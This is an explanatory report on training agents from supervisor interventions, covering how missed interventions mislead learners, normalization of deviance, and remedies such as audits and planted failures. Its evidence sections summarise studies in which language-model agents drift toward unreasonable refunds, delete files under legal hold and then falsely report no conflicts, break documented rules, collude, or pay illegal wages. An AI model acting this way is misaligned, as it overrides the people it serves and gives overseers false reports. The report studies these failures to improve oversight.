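Even a supervisor who never misses anything may not tell the agent enough. In the spacecraft simulation, Pronovost and colleagues tried a supervisor who pressed the stop whenever the craft was descending too fast near the ground. The craft can avoid this penalty by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. An agent trained with Luo and colleagues' method learned to stay away, so it followed the perfectly enforced rule without ever landing.

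An even simpler option for the delivery vehicle is to never leave the depot, which earns it a perfect record if nobody intervenes while it is parked there. Unnecessary interventions make this option more attractive. With f at 2%, a ten-minute trip of 60 flawless windows loses an average of 1.2 points, while staying parked loses none. An imperfect supervisor can therefore lead the agent both to overvalue dangerous shortcuts and to undervalue ordinary driving.

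In Pronovost and colleagues' mathematical description, a policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and therefore how often the supervisor intervenes. Usually many policies share the lowest possible intervention rate. The researchers measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true performance between any two of those policies. The smaller the difference, the more the agent can learn about the task from the interventions.

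Only the best policy avoids all interventions if the supervisor intervenes every time the agent departs from the best possible action. But if the supervisor objects to only one action in one situation, nearly every policy that avoids it remains possible, including useless ones. The learned values give no basis for choosing between these policies, because a gentle landing and endless hovering both have a penalty of 0. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no automatic rule for choosing among the remaining policies works for every task, because whichever policy the rule selects, another would have been better for some possible goal.

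An engineer therefore has to get the missing information from somewhere else. Pronovost and colleagues use the agent's earlier policy, which might come from imitating demonstrations. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, gives each step a score of

−(chance of an intervention) − ω × (difference from the earlier policy),

where ω is a small weight, 0.001 in the landing task. Among the ways to avoid interventions, the agent then prefers those that resemble what it was already doing. An agent that had at least learned to head for the ground continued to do so, but more carefully, and it landed.

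In one variation, the supervisor also objected to descent speeds that the expert itself used. In response, the agent approached the ground more slowly than either the expert or its own earlier policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt when the first landing failed. So staying close to earlier behavior did not prevent the agent from finding new solutions.

The earlier policy has to contain useful information that the interventions lack. When Pronovost and colleagues gave the agent an earlier policy that had learned only from interventions and succeeded about half the time, their method did not meaningfully improve it. In another test, the supervisor reacted only to horizontal motion and had no rule against crashing into the ground, and some of the craft crashed that way.

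Pronovost and colleagues' experiments all used simulated supervisors, so they don't show how informative real people's interventions are. But the lander's problem doesn't depend on human error. An operator who missed nothing would still have to specify that the vehicle should deliver the groceries.

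## Can an agent come to treat uncorrected risks as acceptable?

In the earlier examples, the delivery vehicle's learned penalties were too low, but each settled at a fixed level. Its errors could also grow if it treated each uncorrected risk as the starting point for a slightly larger one. In organizations, this kind of process is called normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a standard because no harm has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 study of the US space shuttle that broke apart shortly after liftoff in 1986, killing all seven people on board.

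### Damaged seals on the space shuttle

The shuttle's booster rockets consisted of segments, and rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping between them. Engineers could check the O-rings only after a flight, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains. On some flights they found damage, and each time they went through similar steps:

1. They saw erosion that the design did not allow for.
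2. They worked out a cause and a remedy, such as adding heat-resistant putty.
3. The shuttle flew again and came back.
4. NASA came to regard that much damage as an acceptable risk.

A backup ring held the gas each time. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its O-ring requirements rather than stop flying to redesign the joint. In it, Vaughan says the people involved "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

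Before the last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F.

Vaughan found from the records that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures, though she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules. The waivers help explain this, because once NASA had waived the requirement, flying with eroded rings no longer violated it.

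Until Vaughan's book appeared, the dominant explanation for the launch was groupthink, in which a group's wish to agree suppresses doubts, according to Astronomy. Gradual acceptance also doesn't explain the night before the launch well, since the engineers objected and named a temperature. But Vaughan doesn't rely on habit alone. In passages quoted on Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*, she argues that pressure to produce and an organizational structure that hid information kept the group's beliefs in place.

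A more general criticism is that the theory is easiest to apply after a disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) supports the theory but concedes that the full evidence exists only after the failure it predicts. Before then, an organization that relaxes a rule may be learning that the rule was too strict. The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found the pattern in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Such studies can show how the process works, but not how often relaxed standards lead to disaster, because nobody investigates the organizations that were right to relax a rule.

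A safe flight is also evidence that ring damage is harmless, though often weak evidence. If the damage either is harmless or causes a disaster on one flight in ten, five safe returns multiply the odds that it is harmless by only about 1.7.

### Experiments with near misses

A near miss is an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, gave two groups the same data on failures and gave one of them an extra paragraph about near misses. The group that read about near misses chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley argue that people count near misses as successes and so feel safer.

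Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), links the effect to how people interpret the event. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger the next time, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened may become more careful. The reassuring interpretation seems to be more common, since AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* describes people as "much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming".

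A supervisor who watches a delivery vehicle pass very close to a cyclist could intervene or let it continue. If the supervisor lets it continue, an algorithm that learns only from interventions can't distinguish a pass with five centimeters to spare from one with two meters to spare, because both appear in its data as "no intervention".

### A vehicle that passes closer each time

Suppose the operator's rules require the vehicle to stay at least 1.5 meters from cyclists. Closer passes save time, so the vehicle tries passing at 1.4 meters. If it decides that this distance is acceptable, it starts the next round from there and tries 1.3 meters. The supervisor has a 40% chance of missing each pass that is too close, independently of the others.

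The chance that the supervisor corrects all 20 such passes is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. At least one uncorrected pass is therefore almost certain, and the first comes after 2.5 tries on average. A vehicle that takes any uncorrected pass as proof that the distance is acceptable will move on to 1.3 meters, then 1.2, and so on. After ten steps, or about 25 tries, it passes cyclists at half a meter.

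A vehicle that averages its experience would find that the supervisor corrected about 60% of the passes at 1.4 meters. If it moves closer only when the supervisor corrects at most 10% of 20 passes, the chance of moving closer by mistake is about 1 in 200,000. But if it moves closer whenever the supervisor corrects fewer than half of them, that chance is 13%.

The miss rates in the table are invented, and a real supervisor would probably miss fewer passes as they became more dangerous. The vehicle that needs only one uncorrected pass would then move toward riskier passes more slowly, but it might not stop soon.

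| Distance | Share of passes missed | Chance of at least one uncorrected pass in 20 | Average corrections in 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m | 40% | over 99.9% | 12 |
| 1.3 m | 30% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 1.2 m | 20% | 98.8% | 16 |
| 1.1 m | 10% | 87.8% | 18 |
| 1.0 m | 5% | 64.2% | 19 |
| 0.9 m | 1% | 18.2% | 19.8 |

If the vehicle gets 20 tries at each distance, it has a 56% chance of coming to accept one meter, even though the supervisor catches 95% of the passes at that distance. The vehicle that averages would stay at 1.5 meters, because the supervisor corrects most passes at every closer distance.

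Most methods that learn from interventions average in some way. With a penalty of 1 point per intervention, a pass at 1.4 meters would get a learned penalty of about 0.6. That penalty is too low, but one missed intervention doesn't reduce it to zero. Expert Intervention Learning is more vulnerable to missed interventions because its opposing labels can balance at a score that still counts as good enough.

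Drift also depends on which earlier version the engineer compares each new version with. Some methods keep an agent close to its earlier behavior, which limits the change in any one round of training. The total change stays small if the comparison is always with the original version. If each version is compared only with the previous one, ten changes of 10 centimeters can add up to a meter without any of them looking large.

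### How far the comparison with NASA holds

NASA's engineers knew what the design required and had seen the eroded rings, but they misinterpreted the warning. The delivery vehicle may never have had a standard. If it learns only from interventions, the 1.5-meter rule is in the operator's handbook but not in the vehicle's training data, so there is no earlier understanding of the rule for it to lose or for anyone to restore.

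Beliefs at NASA spread through meetings, reports and shared work, whereas the vehicle's behavior changes through data. This makes the vehicle's drift easier to reverse in one respect, because an engineer who finds the mislabeled passes can correct them and retrain the system. An organization can't remove shared beliefs that way. But an update can also spread the same error to every vehicle in the fleet overnight.

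The supervisor is more like the people at NASA than the vehicle is. Suppose the supervisor steps in only when a pass is at least 20 centimeters closer than the passes they are used to. They won't correct a change from 1.5 to 1.4 meters. After a few weeks 1.4 meters looks normal, and the vehicle can move to 1.3 without being corrected. Averaging doesn't help, because the supervisor corrects none of the passes. Each pass meets the supervisor's current standard, so the change is visible only by comparison with the written rule.

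Supervisors' standards can also tighten, as people's did in some of the experiments where targets became rare.

### Evidence from AI agents

Few experiments have directly tested whether an agent's behavior drifts when supervisors fail to intervene. The closest studies involve language-model agents that learn from ratings, rewards or records of past actions, not from a supervisor's silence.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds. In each round, one language model wrote a customer's message, a second chose an action such as explaining a policy or issuing a refund, and an evaluator rated the response. The agent stored the results in memory and consulted them in later rounds, but its underlying model did not change. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten queries.

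The agent's behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The logs recorded that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings and to prefer refunds whatever the customer asked for.

The study doesn't show conclusively that the learner took one case as proof, although it looks that way. An appendix describes the preference for refunds as developing gradually while the memory grew, so the one refund may have completed a change that was already under way. A high rating is also explicit approval, a stronger signal than the absence of an intervention. And the ratings may have been unusually misleading, since an evaluator prompt in the appendix instructs a simulated shopper to reward only sales representatives who lie about a product.

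Shao and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They gave seven models invented records of past successes and failures. None of the models acted unsafely without these records, but with them the average unsafe rate was 71.8%. When the researchers told the models to treat the records only as a reference and decide for themselves, the rate fell to 51.4%.

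#### One precedent

A single past decision can mislead an agent even if that decision was right. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 small models on whether to carry out requests such as deleting a file. In one example, the seventh of ten files was under a legal hold, so the model should not have deleted it. In one version of the test, the legal department had already lifted a similar hold on the third file, while in the other version the third file was an ordinary one.

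The most affected model broke the restriction in 84 of 1,536 runs after an ordinary item and in 813 after the similar one. Violations increased in all 13 models, though the increase was not statistically significant in two. Three more precedents added little to the effect of the first. When the researchers changed only the record of the model's earlier action, from carrying out the request to skipping it, the model became more likely to skip the restricted item too.

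One model deleted a file still on hold, then wrote in its closing summary, "No legal hold conflicts encountered". This resembles NASA's redefinition of O-ring damage, except that it happened within a single session with no human supervising. Writing each item's current status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, which suggests that the models had copied their earlier decision instead of checking the status.

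Repeated requests increase the risk. When Tian and colleagues sent the same forbidden request ten times, each in a new session that included the similar item, the most affected model carried it out at least once in about three-quarters of cases.

The vehicle's 20 passes also give it repeated chances to go uncorrected, but blind spots matter here as they do for long records. If the supervisor misses every close pass on 40% of streets and none elsewhere, 20 passes on one randomly chosen street have only a 40% chance of including an uncorrected one. A vehicle that drives all over town, however, will soon reach a street where nobody corrects it. Even a vehicle that averages will move closer there if it keeps a separate average for each street.

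#### When agents do not follow precedent

Some models choose safe actions even when shown a history of harmful ones. In each of 100 scenarios, *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models a record of three harmful past actions and a choice of two safe and two harmful next steps. With a neutral instruction, four of the most capable models never chose a harmful step, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so 76% of the time.

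Rodríguez Salgado then added one sentence telling the models to stay consistent with the past strategy. The four models that had never chosen a harmful step then chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios. When all the past actions were safe, the same sentence led to harmful choices at most 8% of the time. Whether an agent keeps acting as it did before therefore depends partly on its instructions. Instructing an agent to learn from earlier successes, as a memory system might, may have a milder version of this effect.

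#### Learning from uneventful work

Harmless experience can also make an agent less cautious. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect notes from harmless web tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks before it had the notes and 50% afterwards. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the share rose from 17% to 23%. In a follow-up test, replacing the notes with about the same amount of text containing no experience left the rates close to their original levels.

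Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to the content of the notes, which mostly covered how to complete tasks and not when to refrain. Adding records of refusals reduced the problem but made agents refuse more harmless requests. A log of uncorrected work may have a similar gap if it contains few examples of an agent deciding to hold back.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that used a helpful precaution less often because they had rarely needed it recently. The agents could solve math problems by reasoning alone or accept a small penalty to use a coding tool. They repeatedly received easy problems that seldom required the tool, and were then tested on hard ones. After five rounds, one model's use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy from 59% to 45%.

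Han and colleagues also studied groups of eight agents that could gain by colluding. Early successes encouraged more agents to join when two or four colluders were enough, while early failures discouraged them when six or eight were needed. This suggests that the outcomes of the first few deviations matter, so a supervisor who misses early problems might do more harm than one who misses later ones. But the agents responded to gains and losses, not to human corrections.

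#### Silence during a task

A supervisor's silence can affect an agent's behavior even if the agent learns nothing from it for later tasks. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that they could finish only by breaking a documented rule. With three freely available models, agents broke the rule in 53.7% of runs when the simulated user was silent, agreed to everything or expressed trust. They broke it in 41.7% of runs when the user asked them to justify each step. All of these agents had instructions to keep going until the task was done. The result shows that silence restrained the agents less than questioning did, but it doesn't show that they took silence as permission.

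#### Gradual or sudden change

Drift may be hard to spot while it happens. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes it as developing over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any single step. The survey cites simulations in which behavior diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that figure as a rough estimate.

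The refund agent changed much more abruptly. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) also reports a sudden change, in a test where the cost target eventually fell below the legal minimum wage. Five of eight models then paid illegal wages in at least some runs. But the change came when the target itself crossed a legal limit, so the test provides little evidence about how fast agents drift when they learn from experience. An operator can't assume that an agent will get worse slowly enough for someone to notice.

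### Organizations that stop checking

Johann Rehberger's December 2025 essay applies Vaughan's idea to the companies that build and use AI systems, not to the agents themselves. Willison quotes its central argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*: companies let unreliable models take consequential actions, usually nothing goes wrong, and over time the companies lower their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger is especially concerned about attackers who hide instructions in text that a model reads. A company may have escaped such attacks only because nobody has seriously tried one.

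This kind of drift can happen even if the agent never changes. An operator who sees few interventions may give the delivery vehicle's supervisor a second vehicle to watch, then a third. The supervisor will miss more problems and so intervene less often, which may seem to justify adding a fourth vehicle.

Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing normalization of risk from ordinary learning in AI companies' safety policies by checking whether revisions follow competitive pressure or new safety information. A similar check applies to the operator's rule for passing cyclists. Reducing the distance from 1.5 to 1.2 meters could be reasonable after tests of how far cyclists swerve and how precisely the vehicle steers. It would be normalization if the only reason were that the vehicle had been passing at 1.2 meters for months and nobody had stepped in.

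## How can non-intervention be made more informative?

An operator can make log entries that show no intervention more useful by finding out how many problems the supervisor misses, helping the supervisor miss fewer, or recording whether anyone was watching. An engineer can also train the vehicle in a way that accounts for missed problems. Each remedy has a drawback and addresses only some of the reasons a supervisor might do nothing.

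### Auditing untouched windows

The most direct way to measure misses is to have a reviewer check a random sample of untouched windows. If 8 of 500 windows contain a problem, the estimated false omission rate is 1.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 3.1%. The 500 windows contain only 83 minutes of driving, although reviewing them carefully takes longer.

The audit also lets us estimate m. Suppose the delivery vehicle drove for 10,000 windows, in which the supervisor caught 300 problems and left 9,510 windows untouched. A false omission rate of 1.6% implies about 152 misses, so m is 152 / (152 + 300), or about 34%. Because the sample contained only eight bad windows, m could plausibly range from 18% to 50%.

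Audits take more work as the vehicle improves. If only 0.3% of untouched windows contain a problem, a sample of 500 has a 22% chance of containing none. To find eight such windows, a reviewer would have to check about 2,700 on average, or more than seven hours of driving.

An audit helps only if the reviewer can see what the supervisor missed. If the supervisor's camera was badly placed and didn't show how close the vehicle came to open car doors, a reviewer who watches the same video will also approve the driving. Distance measurements from the vehicle's sensors would reveal the problem.

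Reviewers also look for rare problems, so they may miss many of them. The evidence on using a second observer is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an experiment in which people tended to miss the same targets as their partners. In a later experiment, a second observer did reduce misses of rare targets.

The operator can test the reviewer by mixing in 50 windows with problems that the supervisor caught. If the reviewer finds only 40 of these, and finds 8 problems in the random sample, that sample probably contains at least 10. The true number may be higher, because problems that the supervisor caught are likely to be easier to see.

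In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney similarly advises banks to audit errors that reviewers missed and to bring in outside experts who are less used to the system. Her advice is not evidence that audits work. In another example from the article, an AI agent prepares loan documents in three minutes, and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. Checking only a random sample avoids most of that work but leaves most individual errors in place.

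### Planting known failures

If an operator plants 100 failures and the supervisor misses 30, then m is about 30% for failures of that kind, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 40%. The operator already knows where the failures are, so nobody has to review the recording.

Planted failures may also help people notice real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search displays of 12 letters for a T or an O. Each target appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. In one part of the session, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays in with 150 ordinary ones. Every extra display contained a target, and 80% of these targets were the same letter.

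In the ordinary displays, students found 78.9% of the targets that matched the frequently planted letter, up from 70.5% in the part without planted targets. False alarms stayed below 2%. If we ignore them, a "no target" answer multiplied the odds that this letter was absent by about 4.7, up from 3.4.

In another experiment, the researchers planted only one of the two letters, and students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this. Students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they saw planted most often, but they didn't look at more shapes overall. A supervisor who sees many planted red-light violations may therefore get no better at noticing that the vehicle passes too close to car doors. Planting the right failures is also hard when nobody knows yet how the vehicle will fail.

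Planted targets helped even when students received no feedback on them, probably because targets no longer seemed so rare. Becker and colleagues still recommend telling people when they miss one, since a target can't change their expectations if they don't notice it. But feedback on every ordinary window could do harm, since constant feedback was associated with an even stricter criterion in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues.

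#### Earlier attempts

Most earlier attempts to stop people from missing rare targets failed or had a serious drawback. According to Becker and colleagues, showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not help, nor did presenting the display in two halves. The low-prevalence effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, but it returned when they also had to decide whether that item was a target.

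Other methods increased both detections and false alarms. In one experiment that Peltier and Becker describe, when people correctly reported no target, researchers falsely told them 20% of the time that they had missed one. In another, people searched simulated luggage images, 2% of which contained a target, with occasional bursts in which half did. The bursts kept the miss rate down but raised the false alarm rate.

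Chen and Howe compared planted targets with the Australian practice of having two people check every breast scan. Planting targets raised the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%. When the targets were blurred discs that resembled tumors, observers probably found more of them, but false alarms nearly tripled to around 20%, and sensitivity did not clearly improve. The experiment had only 14 initial observers, none of them radiologists.

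Non-intervention can become more informative even when false alarms increase. When the supervisor in the first example began to act on weaker suspicion, m fell from 40% to 15%, so a non-intervention multiplied the odds of acceptable behavior by 6 instead of 2.5. But the supervisor also made 76 more unnecessary interventions in every 1,000 windows. A vehicle trained to avoid interventions would learn from these to treat ordinary driving as undesirable.

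#### Planted weapons at airports

Airports routinely use planted targets. Threat image projection adds X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags, and a screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the system. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted it and screeners found their work more engaging. But performance data are classified, so outside researchers can't easily tell how well the system works.

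Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some planted images look unrealistic. If screeners learn to recognize the fakes, their test results will overstate how many real weapons they would find. The results also have to reach someone who can use them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2016 that, because of software problems, some airports had not submitted their results to the national database every year as required.

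#### Planting failures safely

A planted image of a gun is harmless because there is no gun in the bag, but a vehicle that runs a red light to test its supervisor could kill someone. The operator could add a fake child to the video instead, but the image might hide a real hazard, and sudden braking for a child who isn't there could cause a rear-end collision. The vehicle could ignore braking commands during the test, but then it might also ignore the supervisor's response to a real emergency.

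Showing the supervisor recorded failures while the vehicle is parked would be safer, but they may watch more carefully than usual because they know it is a test. Software agents are easier to test during normal work. Anthropic did this by swapping in a dangerous-looking command that had no effect when testers approved it. In both cases, the operator should mark planted failures in the log so engineers don't mistake them for the agent's own behavior.

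A short test could also help an operator choose supervisors. Peltier and Becker found that people's scores in a 54-trial search with frequent targets predicted how well they found rare ones, with a correlation of 0.67. Testing supervisors directly on rare targets would take much longer.

### Recording attention and asking for approval

The supervisor who answers messages during every other window misses 65% of problems overall. If 2,000 windows contain 100 problems, the supervisor misses 15 while watching and 50 while answering messages. An engineer who treats every window without an intervention as acceptable mislabels all 65.

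With a record of where the supervisor was looking, the engineer could leave the unwatched windows unlabeled, and only 15 problems would be mislabeled. Non-intervention in the remaining windows would then be as informative as it is from a supervisor who watches all the time. Half of the windows would lose their labels, but those labels provided no evidence because the supervisor wasn't watching.

Whether a glance away matters depends on the situation. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested eye-tracking systems in a driving simulator with 91 students, who also did a memory task on a laptop. One type of system took control whenever the driver looked away for too long. Another took control only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. The second type reduced unnecessary automated control without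 making the driving less safe.

The drives lasted less than three minutes, and a technical fault changed how long drivers had to look away before the system reacted. The study tested when to help drivers rather than how to label data, but an engineer could apply the same idea by discarding the label when a supervisor looks away at a junction and keeping it when the supervisor glances away briefly on an empty road.

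Even a perfect gaze record wouldn't show that the supervisor understood what they saw. In the eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, students missed 32% of targets in the part without planted ones. In 17.8% of cases they never looked at the target, so in about 14% they looked straight at it and still reported nothing. Those displays would have counted as properly checked in an attention record. The test-track drivers who crashed into an object while looking at it would likewise have counted as attentive.

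Asking supervisors for explicit approval helps distinguish behavior they judged acceptable from behavior they merely didn't interrupt. The supervisor could mark each time window as acceptable, tolerated or not seen, and the engineer would train only on the windows marked acceptable. A "tolerated" mark could show that the supervisor noticed the vehicle driving on the grass but didn't think it was worth taking over.

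But people can approve without checking, as most of Anthropic's testers did. Frequent questions would also distract a supervisor from the street. An operator could instead replay a few random windows after the trip, when the supervisor has time to look, and ask about those. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, because high confidence with poor accuracy is a sign of complacency.

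### Correcting for misses during training

The engineer can also keep the untouched windows and correct for the misses among them with positive-unlabeled learning, a set of methods for data in which some examples are known to belong to a category and the rest may or may not. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) applied these methods to a specialized database of proteins. Every protein in the database belonged there, but many others that belonged were missing.

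In the delivery vehicle's log, the category is unacceptable behavior. The interventions identify some members, while the untouched windows contain both acceptable behavior and misses. If the supervisor never intervenes unnecessarily and catches every kind of problem at the same rate c, where c = 1 − m, the method is simple:

1. Train a model to predict g, the chance that the supervisor will intervene in a given situation.
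2. Estimate c.
3. Calculate the chance that the behavior is unacceptable as g / c.

The division works because an intervention requires both a problem and a supervisor who catches it, so g equals the chance of a problem multiplied by c. In the parking lot example, dividing the learned penalty of 0.07 by 0.7 gives the correct penalty of 0.10, so the vehicle no longer takes the shortcut. If the supervisor also intervenes unnecessarily at a known rate f, the corrected chance is (g − f) / (1 − m − f).

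Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging g over held-out labeled examples. In an artificial test where the true value was 0.2, they got 0.193 from only 20 such examples. This estimate assumes the recorded data clearly separate the two kinds of example. If the same recorded situation is sometimes acceptable and sometimes not, the average comes out too low. An audit or planted failures can provide an independent estimate of c.

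#### When some problems are easier to catch

A single value of c doesn't work if the supervisor catches some problems more often than others. In the example of the parked van, the supervisor caught 90% of the problems with swinging out but only 30% of those with squeezing past, so the learned penalties were 0.09 and 0.06, although squeezing past was twice as risky. If the vehicle uses both maneuvers equally often, the supervisor catches half of all problems. Dividing both penalties by 0.5 gives 0.18 and 0.12, so squeezing past still looks safer.

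*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) lets the catch rate vary with the situation. Each caught problem then counts as one divided by the catch rate for its kind. A caught squeeze counts as 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3 problems, and a caught swing into the oncoming lane counts as 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. This gives the true rates of 20% and 10%.

The engineer can't work out these catch rates from the log alone. Six interventions per 100 squeezes could mean that 20 were unacceptable and the supervisor caught 30% of them, or that only six were unacceptable and the supervisor caught them all. Bekker and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the catch rate depends on fewer features than acceptability does. For example, the engineer might assume that the catch rate depends only on the lighting and how many vehicles the supervisor was watching.

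If that assumption is wrong, the correction will be wrong too. The correction also can't recover a kind of problem the supervisor never catches, because there are no examples to count more heavily. Newer methods still need some assumption about how labels arise. *PUe* (2026) estimates the catch rates with a neural network, while *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* proposes a different assumption about which examples get labels.

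### Modeling why people intervene

In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model how people decide whether to intervene. They assume that people step in when their own action would be enough of an improvement over what they expect the robot to do to justify the effort. USC, where they work, gives the example of a robot moving quickly toward a glass on a countertop. People are more likely to intervene if the glass is full of water, because knocking it over would matter more.

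In a simplified form, the chance of an intervention is

Φ(A − k),

where A is the advantage of the person's action over the robot's expected action, k is the effort of intervening, and Φ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve. If k is 2, people intervene 16% of the time when A is 1 and 98% of the time when A is 4. Non-intervention is then weak evidence against a small error but strong evidence against a large one.

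MILE trains the robot's policy together with a second neural network that represents what the person expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both networks to predict when the person intervened and when they didn't, and the policy also learns from the person's corrections. Unlike Sirius, MILE doesn't train the policy to copy the robot's own actions simply because nobody intervened.

In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat every method it was compared with, including HG-DAgger, Sirius and RLIF. But the simulated people intervened according to MILE's own model, which gave it an advantage. Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested it with a real person supervising a robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. After four rounds of three attempts each, the robot succeeded 80% of the time, while the methods they compared it with improved little.

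In another study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network trained on earlier interventions. But people intervened around 30% to 40% of the time, so the study can't show how well the model works when failures are rare.

The model also assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do and don't wait to see whether it recovers. Most importantly, it has no term for whether they are looking. With k at 2 and A at 4, someone who always watches fails to intervene about 2% of the time, while someone who looks away half the time fails to intervene about 51% of the time. MILE would treat the lack of intervention in both cases as strong evidence that the robot had made no large error. An engineer who had a record of the person's attention could add the missing term by multiplying the chance of an intervention by the chance that the person was looking.

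### Discarding, down-weighting and adding outcomes

HG-DAgger discards the untouched windows, which also removes most examples of good ordinary driving. Sirius keeps them at a lower weight, which makes the corrections count for more but doesn't separate missed problems from good driving. If 2.1% of the untouched windows contain a problem, the share is still 2.1% when every untouched window counts half as much.

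The evidence for choosing between these methods is limited. In the simulated highway experiment with late interventions, discarding untouched driving worked much better than treating it as approved. In the block-fitting task, MILE did better than methods that discarded or down-weighted untouched behavior. Neither experiment compared all of these approaches under a supervisor whose attention wandered naturally, so discarding is the safer choice when an engineer knows little about how carefully the supervisor watched. Keeping the agent close to an earlier policy that already does the task well can also limit the damage.

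Outcome data, such as crashes or customer complaints, can reveal problems even when no one was watching. But most problems cause no visible harm. If one in 1,000 dangerously close passes ends in a collision, a vehicle has a 61% chance of making 500 such passes without one. Counting those passes as safe because none ended in a collision would repeat the mistake of treating non-intervention as approval.

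Sensor data can help with problems that cause no harm. If the vehicle records its distance to every cyclist, the engineer can label each pass closer than 1.5 meters as unacceptable, whether or not the supervisor intervened. This works only for rules that the engineer can check with sensor data, and only if the sensors detect the cyclist.

### Which remedy fits which cause

An operator who knows why supervisors fail to intervene can choose a remedy that fits the cause. A random audit can help estimate how common most of these causes are, if the reviewer has enough information to recognize the problems.

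| Why the supervisor did not intervene | Most useful remedies |
|---|---|
| Saw the problem but tolerated it | Ask for explicit judgments; audit against written rules |
| Waited for a recovery or noticed too late | Use a learning method that allows for delay; add sensor or outcome data |
| Was not watching | Record attention and leave unwatched windows unlabeled |
| Watched but did not recognize the problem | Plant similar failures; audit with better information than the supervisor had |
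| Caught some kinds of problem less often than others | Estimate a separate catch rate for each kind and correct for it during training |
| Had no time to respond | Add sensor or outcome data |
| Tried to intervene but the controls failed | Record failed commands and lost connections |
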